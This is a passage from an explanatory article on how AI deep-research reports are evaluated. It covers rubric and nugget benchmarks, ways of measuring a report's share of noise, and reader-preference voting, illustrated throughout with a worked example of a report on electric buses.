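Pykälä and Kaski couldn't tell how much of the variation came from finding different pages and how much from writing about the same pages differently. They point to work on variation in answers, findings and citations that Haotian Zhai and colleagues published in February 2026. Zhai's team models a research agent as repeatedly deciding what information to get next, based on what it has found so far. A small random difference early in this process can grow, much as the paired runs in Xiao's experiment diverged after the same first query.

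A second run is an easy way for the transport officer to find pages that the first one missed. If the two reports recommend different things, the first recommendation may have depended on which pages the tool happened to open. If they agree, the officer has learned less, because both runs may share a bias in choosing what to read.

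## Whether the reports cover what matters and add insight

Researchers have several ways to measure what a report leaves out, which fact-checking doesn't show. Some ask people to write criteria for each question, some compare the report with another report on the same question, and some take facts and conclusions from an expert's published article. Scores depend heavily on the method. In September 2026, ChatGPT's deep-research tool scored 74% on criteria that people had written and 47% on criteria taken from experts' articles.

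### How a rubric becomes a score

In *ResearchRubrics*, which came out in November 2025, each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5 are for things an answer can't do without, and weights of 1 to 3 are for things that improve it. Negative weights are for faults. An automated judge decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The score is:

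sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of the positive weights

Suppose the transport officer's report on electric buses faces these six criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the range at minus ten degrees | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Recommends whether to replace the 40 buses | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Compares lifetime costs with diesel | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Includes the cost of new batteries | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
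| Suggests a trial on one route | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Wanders off into private electric cars | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The positive weights add up to 18 and the report earns 8.5 points, so it scores 47%. If the judge gives no credit for partial answers, the same report earns 5 points and scores 28%.

The exact weights may matter less than they seem to. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) tried five other sets of weights. The three tools stayed in the same order, and every score moved by less than 1.5 points. Relaxing a rule that rejected some reports outright had a much larger effect, raising Claude's score by 11.7 points.

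### Criteria written by people

ResearchRubrics has 2,593 criteria for its 101 questions. For each question, one person drafted the criteria, a second reviewed them and a third made the final changes. The paper calls these people experts, meaning that they have a strong background in science or technology and are good at designing tests. They chose subjects they were familiar with but weren't necessarily specialists in, so their criteria are probably closer to what a well-informed reader expects than to what a leading researcher would look for.

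| Tool, 2025 | With partial credit | Without partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity | 56.6% | 48.7% |

Two kinds of criteria made up 45 to 50% of the failures. One kind covers things a knowledgeable reader would expect but the question doesn't mention, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. The other covers synthesis, which means connecting the sources' findings rather than just listing them. The tools did better on clear writing and on points the user had explicitly asked for. Scores also fell as questions required longer chains of reasoning.

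Later scores in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* suggest that the tools are worse at meeting unstated expectations and at synthesis than at meeting explicit requirements. ChatGPT's tool scored 84% on explicit requirements, 70% on unstated ones and 69% on synthesis. Gemini's scored 76%, 60% and 60%. The 45 to 50% figure is weaker evidence because it is a share of all failures, and unstated expectations are among the most numerous criteria in the benchmark. They would make up many of the failures even if the tools were equally bad on every type of criterion.

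Longer reports tended to score higher, but the link was weak. In the main analysis, the correlation was 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI, so length accounts for only about 6 to 8% of the variation in each tool's scores. The correlation was weaker for Perplexity. Some criteria penalise wordiness, but the final score isn't adjusted for length. To find out whether length itself raises the judge's scores, researchers would have to vary a report's length while keeping its information the same.

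Perplexity based the questions in *DRACO* on requests that people had made to its own deep-research tool, removing private details and making the questions harder. This makes them more realistic than questions invented for a test, but they reflect what Perplexity's users ask for. Perplexity also designed the test, and its own tool came first. An earlier version of the tool came last of three in ResearchRubrics, which comes mainly from the data company Scale AI. The tool may have improved between the two tests, but an independent group still needs to confirm its first place in DRACO.

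### Why 50 is not half marks

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, use a different method, which they call RACE. For each of 100 questions, a language model writes criteria for comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability, and decides how much each should count. It then scores two reports side by side, the one under test and a reference report on the same question. The result, on a scale of 100, is:

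100 × report's points ÷ (report's points + reference's points)

If both reports get 8 points, the score is 50. If the tested report gets 9 and the reference gets 6, the score is 60. Even a report with twice as many points as the reference scores only 67, so good systems get similar scores. ResearchRubrics cites scores below 50 on this benchmark as agreeing with its own finding that no tool reached 70%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because a score just under 50 means a report is nearly as good as the reference.

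The reference reports also came from an AI tool rather than human experts. Du and colleagues took them from the April 2025 version of Google's deep-research tool, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their original results, Google's tool scored 48.9, OpenAI's 47.0, Perplexity's 42.3 and Grok's 40.2. Google's score is about what you'd expect from comparing a tool with itself, and the judge was also a Gemini model.

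The reference is there because judges tend to give everything high marks when they see one report at a time. When Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) were training an open research model at Ohio State University, described in *QUEST*, about half of the reports scored close to the maximum without a reference. In Du and colleagues' tests, the judge agreed with human experts on which of two reports was better 71% of the time with the reference and 67% without it. Removing all the weights made almost no difference to this agreement.

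### Facts taken from experts' articles

*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaced the AI-written reference with 132 published articles by human experts, including journal reviews and government reports. A language model extracted criteria from each article, and people then revised them, with more than 400 hours of expert review. The final set has 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, about 71 per question.

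Each criterion contains the answer itself, according to the project's guide to *DeepResearch Bench II*. The bus report might have to state that range fell from 250 to 170 kilometres in winter, within a set margin of error, and not just discuss winter range. The criteria fall into three groups: information recall (the facts), analysis (conclusions drawn from the facts) and presentation. In January 2026, even the best systems satisfied fewer than half of the criteria.

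Meituan's LongCat team later ran this test and two others on its own system and on three commercial tools, and reported the results in September 2026:

| Test | Gemini (3.7 Flash) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Claude (Opus 5) | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, overall (50 = parity) | 50.2 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 55.3 |
| DeepResearch Bench, insight (50 = parity) | 50.7 | 55.8 | 53.9 | 56.5 |
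| DeepResearch Bench II, recall | 41.8% | 42.0% | 44.4% | 46.4% |
| DeepResearch Bench II, analysis | 51.3% | 52.3% | 51.2% | 60.7% |
| DeepResearch Bench II, presentation | 84.8% | 87.0% | 81.0% | 83.1% |
| DeepResearch Bench II, overall | 46.7% | 47.2% | 48.2% | 51.4% |
| ResearchRubrics, no partial credit | 64.9% | 74.2% | 72.9% | 79.8% |

The presentation scores are about twice the recall scores. Readers can tell at once that a report is clear and well organised, but not that it lacks more than half of the facts in an expert's article. This fits Ruthenis's experience of being impressed at first and disappointed later.

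The recall scores of 42 to 46% are based on criteria from one article per question, and a second expert would have chosen some different facts. The scores therefore don't show what share of an expert's work the tools can do. We would need that second expert's score to know how far behind the tools are. If a report relies on the original article for a fact, the judge gives −1, which is worse than the score for leaving the fact out. This discourages tools from copying the answer, but it also penalizes them for using what may be the best source.

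LongCat's first place deserves caution because its makers ran the comparison. Its lead over ChatGPT on DeepResearch Bench is only 0.3 points, and the team doesn't claim that the lead is statistically significant. The team also used some benchmark questions to compare versions of its system during development, which may have helped the system fit the tests. Some tools' scores don't cover every question, and Claude's overall ResearchRubrics score came from an outside source that the team couldn't check. On the team's own private test, ChatGPT beat LongCat by 76.6 to 76.0.

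The commercial tools have improved, though not evenly. On ResearchRubrics without partial credit, the score for ChatGPT's tool rose from 60% in 2025 to 74%, while Gemini's rose only from 62% to 65%. On DeepResearch Bench II, with the same judge, the score for OpenAI's tool rose from 43% with o3 to 47%, and Google's from 40% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47%. The older scores come from the benchmark's official leaderboard, so small differences may reflect how the two teams ran the test.

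In one of LongCat's reports, omissions remained after several checks. The task was to review methods for managing investment portfolios. A critic agent noticed that the plan left out a method called Deep Portfolio Theory, and another agent added it. The final report covered that method but missed other items on the answer key, including the work of the economist Jack Treynor.

### Breadth and depth

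Two reports can contain the same number of expected points but differ greatly in breadth and depth. Suppose the officer's answer key has four subjects (range, cost, charging and other towns), each with a chain of three points. For range, the points are, in order, the normal range, the range in frost, and how much of the loss comes from heating. A report that makes the first point on all four subjects contains four of the 12 points. So does a report that makes all three points on range and one on cost, but says nothing about charging or other towns.

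*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) scores coverage and insight separately, using 144 questions built from Wikipedia. Starting from one article, a language model followed links up to three steps away and turned each relation between two subjects into a criterion. Each question covers ten branches and about 300 relations, but the tool is given only the question.

Breadth gives all ten branches equal weight. Depth rewards reports for following a chain without gaps, and gives most weight to the branches they cover best. For each question, the overall score is:

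√(breadth × depth)

A report with 36% breadth and 64% depth therefore scores 48%, slightly less than the ordinary average of 50%. These are seven of the 16 systems:

| System | Overall | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with web search | 57.0% | 53.1% | 61.9% |
| Grok 4.5 with web search | 51.0% | 49.1% | 53.7% |
| OpenAI deep research (o3) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 47.8% | 43.1% | 54.0% |
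| Perplexity deep research | 46.1% | 40.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search | 45.5% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Qwen deep research | 35.2% | 29.3% | 43.4% |

Two ordinary models with web search beat all three dedicated deep-research tools, but this isn't a fair test of the deep-research design because OpenAI's tool ran on the much older o3. All 16 systems scored higher on depth than on breadth, possibly because the depth formula gives extra weight to a report's best branches.

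Claude Opus 4.8 built the test, which may have helped Claude Opus 5. To check, Huang and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild the test for ten cases. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

A similar caution applies to Qwen3.8 Max's scores of 37% with its own web search and 48% in a framework the researchers built. That framework searches only Wikipedia, which is also the source of the answer key.

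Three experts also rated 72 of the reports. Their ratings of overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the combined score and 0.60 with a plain count of criteria. So the experts seem to care how the covered points fit together as well as how many there are. But a link between two Wikipedia articles isn't necessarily something a reader needs to know. A good briefing for the transport officer would score badly here because it would leave out most of 300 related facts.

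### What the insight scores measure

None of these tests directly measures whether a report contains a new idea. *O-Researcher* (2026) describes the insight part of RACE as covering analysis, novelty and depth beyond gathering information. But the judge receives only the question, the criteria and the two reports. It doesn't search the literature or read the report's sources, so it can't distinguish a conclusion the tool worked out from one found on a web page.

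The judge may not separate insight from coverage very well either. In LongCat's results, each system's insight score is within 1.3 points of its comprehensiveness score. Thorough reports may be more insightful, or a good overall impression may raise both scores. The consulting benchmark's five criteria are also correlated, at 0.60 on average.

The analysis criteria in DeepResearch Bench II are more concrete, because each one contains a conclusion from an expert's article. A report passes if it states that conclusion, even if the tool copied it from another page, but gets no credit for a sound conclusion that the expert hadn't thought of. All four systems did better on analysis than on recall, which may be because the experts' conclusions are widely published while the exact figures behind them are harder to find.

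Some rubrics reward organisation as much as reasoning. In the general rubric of *Dr. Bench* (2025), a report gets two points for having an introduction, a body and a conclusion, and two points for logical reasoning such as cause and effect or comparison. Headings and smooth transitions earn one point each. *RubricAtlas* (2026) instead checks which of the analyses found in expert reports a tool has carried out. It leaves the validity of the arguments out of the score because the rules for judging them need more testing.

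Suppose the officer's report combines data on heating with the fact that the town's steepest route is also its longest, and recommends keeping eight diesel buses for that route. This would be a useful inference if none of the sources had made it. To credit the report with the inference, someone would have to search the sources for the same recommendation and then ask a transport expert whether it made sense. An automated judge comparing two reports does neither, so its scores can't settle the disagreement between Mollick and Cowen over whether deep-research reports contain anything original.

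### Comparisons by human readers

Xie and colleagues asked four people to rank reports from four systems on the 100 DeepResearch Bench questions. The readers saw the reports in random order and didn't know which system had written each one. Each ranking was an overall judgment of readability, insight, comprehensiveness and how well the reports followed the instructions. A rank of 1 is best, and ranking at random would give every system an average of 2.5.

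| System | Average rank |
|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1.83 |
| Gemini deep research (3.6 Flash) | 2.09 |
| QUEST | 2.29 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 3.79 |

Xie and colleagues make QUEST, so they had a stake in the result, though they ranked it third. OpenAI's tool also beat Google's in the LongCat team's tests and in Lee's blind test. The questions cover 22 fields, and four people probably don't know them all well enough to notice what a report leaves out. Their ranking is probably better evidence of how well the reports read than of how complete they are.

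The ranking also included no reports by human experts, so it can't show whether any of the tools matches an expert. Lee's readers judged the reports against professional work, but they had no professional's report to compare them with. Skarlinski and colleagues ran a blind comparison with human writing in 2024, but their experts graded individual statements from encyclopedia articles rather than whole articles. A fairer test would give the same question to a tool and to several experts, have specialists compare the reports without knowing who wrote them, and record how long each expert took.

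For people who already find the tools useful, the best evidence is how well the tools do what users ask. The four systems in LongCat's tests scored 76 to 87% on explicit requirements in ResearchRubrics. They did worse on unstated requirements, so the officer would probably get a better report by asking explicitly for battery replacement costs and winter results from other towns. This doesn't help users who don't know what to ask for, and Tay thinks they have the most to gain from an overview.

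Critics who find the reports thin are right that a polished report can leave out much of what an expert would include. Their complaint that the usual scores hide these gaps is true of RACE, because a report can score above 50 by improving on an older AI report with the same gaps. The recall score in DeepResearch Bench II shows the gaps, but it doesn't measure how much of the remaining text is worth reading.

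## How to define and calculate the share of noise

To find out how much of a report is worth reading, someone has to go through it sentence by sentence and decide what counts as noise.

Suppose the transport officer's report on electric buses has 50 sentences, and a careful reader sorts them like this:

| Kind of sentence | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | "Range fell from 250 to 170 kilometres in frost." | 22 |
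| Repeated | The same fall in range, told again in the summary | 8 |
| Off the question | "Sales of private electric cars rose last year." | 7 |
| Generic | "Every town should weigh the costs and benefits carefully." | 6 |
| Unsupported | "Most drivers prefer electric buses", with a link to a page about ticket prices | 7 |
| False | "The buses lost 40% of their range in January", when the company's records show 25% | 0 |

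A narrow measure of noise counts only useless sentences, meaning those that are repeated, off-question or generic. By this measure, 21 of the 50 sentences are noise, or 42%. A broad measure also counts unsupported and false sentences, which raises the total to 28, or 56%.

The officer can use the narrow figure to see how much an editor could delete without losing anything, and the broad figure to see how much of the report is unusable as it stands. An unsupported sentence that is true would become useful if its link were corrected. DeepTRACE found that between a fifth and a half of the citations from four well-known products failed, so the broad figure for a commercial report may reflect bad links more than bad writing. A false sentence can do far more damage than a repeated one, but each adds 2% to the total here, so it is better to publish the count for each kind of noise than the total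 alone.

A sentence can also be both repeated and unsupported, so counting requires a rule that gives each sentence only one label. One workable rule is to label the off-question, repeated and generic sentences first, then check sources only for the rest. Checking sources first would leave the broad share unchanged but could lower the narrow share.

### Noise depends on the reader

Suppose the officer already knows five of the facts in the report, which take up eight of the 22 useful sentences. For this reader, narrow noise rises from 42% to 58%, although the report is the same.

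One way to deal with this is to describe the reader in the question. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests for search systems, does this in its RAGTIME test of report writing. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an archaeologist who wants a report on the architecture of Machu Picchu to guide an expedition's fieldwork. Of the 50 questions in the main test, 11 came with two reader backgrounds, so the same question could call for different reports.

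Narrow questions also leave more room for padding than broad ones. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label each claim in long answers as vital, somewhat important or less important to the question. When the question had a single answer, such as the number of planets, 46% of the claims were labeled less important, compared with 22% for open-ended questions. A less important claim isn't always noise, however.

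The answer key also reflects someone's judgement. The designers of one evaluation method call nuggets "opinions instead of facts". In a 2024 TREC test, people wrote about 14 nugget questions for each report request. When they later read the reports, they found crucial facts that the sources supported but the key lacked. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), there were between 0.6 and 1.9 such facts per report, depending on the language of the sources. A program that checked the reports only against the key would have counted these facts as noise.

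### How researchers came to count nuggets

Ellen Voorhees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested the idea in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003), using short answers to questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" Assessors listed the facts that could belong in an answer and marked some as vital. Recall was the share of the vital facts that an answer contained.

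Voorhees also wanted to measure precision, the share of an answer's facts that were on the list. That required a count of all the facts in the answer, which the assessors found unworkable. How many facts are there, for instance, in a remark that someone stars in a television remake of *Rear Window* on Sunday? Voorhees used length instead. Each nugget, vital or optional, earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. An answer within its allowance had a precision of 1. For a longer answer, the formula comes down to:

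precision = allowance ÷ length

Optional nuggets therefore excused some length but earned no recall. A final score combined the two measures:

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Voorhees set β at 5, which makes recall five times as important as precision, and acknowledged that the number was arbitrary.

One answer to "Who is Christopher Reeve?" contained two of the three vital nuggets and one optional nugget, which gave it a recall of two thirds and a length allowance of 300 characters. Because the answer was under 200 characters, within the allowance, its precision was perfect, even though two of its five fragments, including "the name attraction", matched no nugget.

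The bus report shows how little the score changes with noise in a long text. Suppose the answer key has 20 nuggets, all vital, and the report contains 14 of them. If its sentences average 100 characters, the report has 5,000 characters and an allowance of 1,400, so precision is 0.28 and the score is 0.66. Deleting all 28 noisy sentences would raise the score only to 0.70. With β at 1, the same deletion would raise it from 0.40 to 0.67. The choice of β also changed the ranking in Voorhees's test, where one system, whose answers averaged 165 characters, rose from fourth place to first when precision counted for more.

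In 2004, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed weighting each nugget by how many human-written summaries included it. A plain nugget count treats a false statement the same as a harmless one that isn't on the list, and it ignores citations. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a framework called ARGUE. In ARGUE, each nugget is a question with one or more acceptable answers, such as "How far do the buses run in frost?" and "170 kilometres". A sentence gets credit only if it gives an acceptable answer and cites a document that contains that answer.

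An evaluator using ARGUE makes eight kinds of yes-or-no judgement. According to *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), these produce two main scores, nugget recall and sentence precision. Precision is a poor guide to noise, since it leaves out sentences that need no citation, such as introductions, and counts supported facts as correct even if they aren't in the key. It does the latter partly because people disagree about what belongs in the key. If the six generic sentences in the bus report need no citation, 44 remain. The 37 useful, repeated and off-question sentences all have support, so precision is 37 out of 44, or 84%, even though more than half of the report is noise.

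### Recall, density and relevant sentences

The measures below come closer to measuring the share of noise. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculated the first three with AutoARGUE, a version of ARGUE that uses a language model as the judge. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) added sentence novelty.

| Measure | Formula | Bus report |
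|---|---|---|
| Nugget recall | Distinct nuggets in the report ÷ nuggets in the key | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% |
| Nugget density | Distinct nuggets in the report ÷ sentences | 14 ÷ 50 = 0.28 |
| Relevant sentences | Sentences with a nugget ÷ all sentences | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |
| Sentence novelty | Sentences that add a new nugget ÷ all sentences | 14 ÷ 50 = 28% |

The relevant-sentence measure counts 40% of the bus report's sentences as irrelevant. That is close to the narrow noise share of 42%, but the two figures cover different sentences. The 40% includes the seven unsupported sentences and leaves out the eight repeated ones, because a repeated sentence still contains a nugget. If the report repeated the fall in range in 50 more sentences, its irrelevant share would drop to 20%.

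Sentence novelty catches repetition, but it is too strict. In this example, each of the 14 nuggets first appears in its own sentence. The other eight useful sentences add detail, such as a second town's winter range, to a nugget already introduced, so they don't count as novel. This measure would count 72% of the report as adding nothing.

Density isn't a share at all. A value of 0.28 doesn't mean that 28% of the sentences are useful, and a sentence with three nuggets has a density of 3. It also depends on the size of the answer key:

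density = recall × nuggets in the key ÷ sentences

Densities based on keys of very different lengths aren't comparable, because a longer key can give the same text a higher density. With 20 nuggets in the key, no 50-sentence report can have a density above 0.40. In the rehearsal for RAGTIME, a language model turned passages that people had highlighted into an average of 146 nuggets per request. In the main test, people wrote the nuggets themselves and averaged 16 per request.

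All these measures also depend on a yes-or-no decision about each nugget. "Electric buses lose some range in winter" might earn the same credit as the exact figure. Some evaluators instead use a scale from 0 to 5, which captures that difference but makes the result harder to read as a count.

### Why density needs recall beside it

Cutting noise raises density, but so does cutting almost everything. Here are five versions of the bus report:

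| Version | Sentences | Nuggets | Recall | Density | Broad noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 14 | 70% | 0.28 | 56% |
| A perfect editor deletes all the noise | 22 | 14 | 70% | 0.64 | 0% |
| An imperfect filter deletes 20 noisy and 6 useful sentences | 24 | 11 | 55% | 0.46 | 33% |
| Ten sentences with one nugget each | 10 | 10 | 50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| One sentence | 1 | 1 | 5% | 1.00 | 0% |

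The one-sentence version has no noise and ties for the highest density, but it is useless to someone deciding about 40 buses. Recall alone doesn't penalize noise, so a tool could paste in every page it found without lowering its score. An evaluation therefore needs to report recall alongside noise share or density.

Real filters behave more like the imperfect one. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz and colleagues used a program to discard sentences that covered none of the nuggets their system had drawn up. Density rose by 11% to 140%, depending on report length, while recall tended to fall. Some of the gain may not be real, because the program used the evaluator's own prompts, which can let a system game nugget scores.

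### Comparing a report with an ideal one

A density of 0.28 is hard to judge without knowing what a good report would achieve. Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, compare a text with an ideal set of passages that together answer every question in the key. They count tokens rather than sentences:

relative density = √((coverage ÷ tokens) ÷ (ideal coverage ÷ ideal tokens))

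Suppose an expert could cover all 20 nuggets in 500 words, and the officer's report covers 70% of them in 1,000. The report then covers 35% as many nuggets per word as the expert's text. Taking the square root raises this score to 59%, on the assumption that further gains matter less as a text approaches the ideal.

The square root makes wordy texts look better than they are. In Ju and colleagues' tests on two sets of news questions, some of the better systems scored 64 and 70 out of 100. Squaring those scores shows that their texts answered only about 41% and 49% as many questions per token as the ideal passages. Summaries written by people scored 108 and 111, but they had an advantage because the questions came from them. The measure also doesn't distinguish repetition from padding or other wasted words.

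### Looking for repetition and padding

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* describes a direct test for repetition. An automated judge compares paragraphs two at a time and gives each pair a score from 0 to 4, where 4 means no overlap. The report's score is the average:

redundancy score = sum of the pair scores ÷ number of pairs

In 2025, Perplexity's reports averaged 3.71, OpenAI's 3.52, Qwen's 3.50 and Gemini's 3.15. Perplexity's were also by far the shortest, at about 1,200 tokens, and Gemini's were the longest, at about 9,200.

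Averaging can hide much repetition. Suppose the bus report has ten paragraphs, which make 45 pairs, and the eight repeated sentences cause overlap in four of those pairs. If these four score 2 each and the rest score 4, the average is 3.82, close to perfect, even though 16% of the sentences are repeats. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of paragraphs, reaching 780 for a 40-paragraph report, so *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* limits the comparison to 30 pairs. The test also misses a sentence repeated within a paragraph.

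Generic text is harder to detect. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) uses idea density, which estimates the number of ideas from the verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, and divides it by the number of words. A simple count of those words gives five ideas in nine words for "Public transport plays an important role in modern cities" and four in nine for "Range fell from 250 to 170 kilometres in frost", though the officer needs the second sentence. The full method adjusts the count for common word patterns but still doesn't account for the officer's question.

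A judge can instead read the whole report and rate how concise it is. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for illustrated reports, uses a scale from 1 to 10 that penalises repetition, filler and padding. This can catch a report that feels bloated even if no two paragraphs overlap. But a 5 doesn't mean that half the text is noise, and an editor can't use it to work out what to cut. *TVIR* also folds conciseness into a broader score for writing quality, on which all nine systems scored between 67 and 72 out of 100. With gaps that small, a wordy report could make up the difference with clear organisation and a consistent style.

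### Giving important errors more weight

One wrong sentence barely changes a report's average accuracy, even if that sentence is important. Suppose five sentences in the bus report contain the recommendation and the main reasons for it, and one of them gives the wrong range in frost. If every other sentence is true, the report is 98% accurate overall but only 80% accurate in those five sentences.

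Wanner and colleagues calculate this second figure by counting only vital claims:

vital precision = supported vital claims ÷ all vital claims

They do the same for vital nuggets to measure recall, and add a simple warning if any vital claim lacks support or any vital nugget is missing. To show why this is needed, they removed or falsified the most important fact in each of the answers to 6,733 questions. An ordinary accuracy score fell by only about 5 to 7% when the fact was wrong and hardly changed when it was missing.

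A warning about the range figure would be more useful to the officer than a noise share. But Wanner and colleagues rely on a language model to decide which claims are vital, and their measures ignore all other claims, so a report with five sound vital sentences and 500 irrelevant ones would get a perfect score.

DeepResearchGym, a test environment from Carnegie Mellon University and two Portuguese institutions, has a different way to separate missing facts from wrong ones. Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearchGym*, took questions from Bing's search logs and had a language model extract key points from the pages that people had clicked on. They then calculated two scores:

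- *Key-point recall* is the number of key points a report supports, divided by all key points.
- *Key-point contradiction* is the number of key points a report contradicts, divided by all key points.

A low contradiction score can mean that a system wrote very little. On 1,000 questions, Perplexity's deep-research model supported 72.5% of the key points and contradicted 1.1%. Search-R1, a system designed for short answers, contradicted only 0.8% but supported 5.5%. Of the key points that each system either supported or contradicted, Perplexity's model contradicted about 1.5% and Search-R1 about 13%.

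Neither score depends on the report's length. If the 20 nuggets in the bus report were key points, the report would score 70% for recall and, with no false sentences, 0% for contradiction. Adding ten pages about private cars would change neither score. An invented claim would also go undetected unless it contradicted a key point.

### Sentences, words or minutes

Sentences are easy to count, but they differ in length and can contain several claims. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) points out that a judge then has to give one verdict on all the claims in a sentence. For example, the invented sentence saying that Kaldvik bought twelve electric buses and cut its fuel bill by a fifth could have support for the purchase but not for the saving. The judge would then have to either count the supported purchase as noise or count the unsupported saving as useful.

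Punctuation and formatting can also distort the count. In RAGTIME, Lawrie and colleagues list reports from the German research centre DFKI that averaged more than 10,000 characters but only one sentence each. For those reports, nugget density would equal the number of nuggets.

Counting words avoids that problem and can give a different answer. The table uses invented lengths for the sentences in the bus report and assumes the officer reads four words a second but skims repeated and generic sentences at twice that speed.

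| Kind of sentence | Sentences | Words per sentence | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 22 | 24 | 528 | 132 |
| Repeated | 8 | 15 | 120 | 15 |
| Off the question | 7 | 28 | 196 | 49 |
| Generic | 6 | 12 | 72 | 9 |
| Unsupported | 7 | 20 | 140 | 35 |
| Broad noise share | 56% | | 50% | 45% |

Reading time best reflects the burden noise puts on the officer, but it is the hardest to measure because it varies between readers and depends on what the officer does with a doubtful sentence. If the officer spends a minute looking for a source for each of the seven unsupported sentences, noise takes up 80% of the time.

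For most comparisons, words are the best compromise as a unit. A program can count them the same way in every report, and a long digression counts for more than a short stock phrase. It is still convenient to label whole sentences and add up their words afterwards.

### Densities of real systems

The published densities come mainly from research systems rather than commercial products. Dietz and colleagues tested their own system, CRUCIBLE, and several others on report requests from the 2024 TREC test:

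| System | Nugget recall | Nugget density | Sentence novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUCIBLE | 43% | 0.45 | 26% |
| BulletPoints | 51% | 0.34 | 24% |
| GINGER, with GPT-4o | 24% | 0.26 | 16% |
| GINGER, with Llama | 24% | 0.13 | 10% |
| GPT-Researcher | 18% | 0.10 | 8% |

BulletPoints found more nuggets than CRUCIBLE but used more sentences for each one. A second table in the same paper switches CRUCIBLE's density and novelty figures. A report can't have more sentences that add a new nugget than it has nuggets, so 0.45 is almost certainly the density. Dietz and colleagues worked closely with the people who ran the test and built the scoring program, which probably helped CRUCIBLE.

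In RAGTIME, people checked 24,399 sentences in reports from 13 teams' systems and found a nugget in 9,485 of them, or 39%. Some of the other 61% weren't noise, because the answer keys left out some useful facts. The 39% also includes repeated sentences and sentences whose citations didn't support them.

In RAGTIME, a team from Johns Hopkins University used the same systems to write reports with limits of 2,000 and 10,000 characters. The short reports averaged 12 sentences and the long ones 51. According to the automated judge, recall rose from about 35% to 50% with the higher limit. The average key had 16 nuggets, so density fell from roughly 0.45 to 0.16 nuggets per sentence. Some of the extra text may have been useful detail that wasn't in the key.

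The 2025 results of ResearchRubrics, which had about 26 criteria per question, allow a rough calculation for commercial tools. If a tool's score is close to the share of criteria it met, Gemini met about 2.1 criteria per 1,000 words, ChatGPT 2.4 and Perplexity 6.9. Perplexity's reports met about 12 or 13 criteria each, compared with 15 or 16 for the other two, but were less than a third as long. These aren't true nugget densities, because the criteria cover faults and style as well as facts, and some count more toward the score.

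## How readers judge usefulness, and what checking costs them

Most users decide how much of a report to check from the impression they form as they read, without counting the noise or comparing every claim with its source. That impression is a poor guide to what needs checking if a long text with many links impresses readers whether or not the links support it.

### What wins a reader's vote

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where a user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed chatbots with web search, and votes for the better one. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the site collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models.

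To find out what the winning answers had in common, the team used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their games. It gives each chatbot a strength, and the gap between two strengths determines how likely each is to win. The team then added the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b + βd))

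Here a and b are the strengths of the two chatbots, and d is the lead of A's answer on the feature, on a normalised scale. The coefficient β comes from the votes and is zero if the feature has no link with winning. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for two equally strong chatbots and a lead of one unit.

| Feature | Coefficient (β) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
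| Length, simple factual questions only | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict their claim | Not significant | – |

Irrelevant citations correlated with an answer winning almost as strongly as supporting citations did. If users had opened the links and cared about what they found, answers with irrelevant citations should have lost votes. But the "irrelevant" group includes claims that differ only subtly from the source, and a user could miss the difference even with the page open.

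The citation result is weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests. It comes from about 800 conversations in which a language model labelled the citations. Fuller answers also tend to contain more citations of both kinds, so users may have voted for the extra content rather than the links. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is only correlational.

Users slightly preferred answers that cited technical sites, blogs or social media over those that cited Wikipedia. The team found that the Wikipedia articles cited in losing answers were often too broad for the question or not recent enough, which are sensible reasons to reject those answers.

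Expert annotators who looked at 100 of the votes agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may reflect the annotators' expertise, but only the user knew why they had asked the question.

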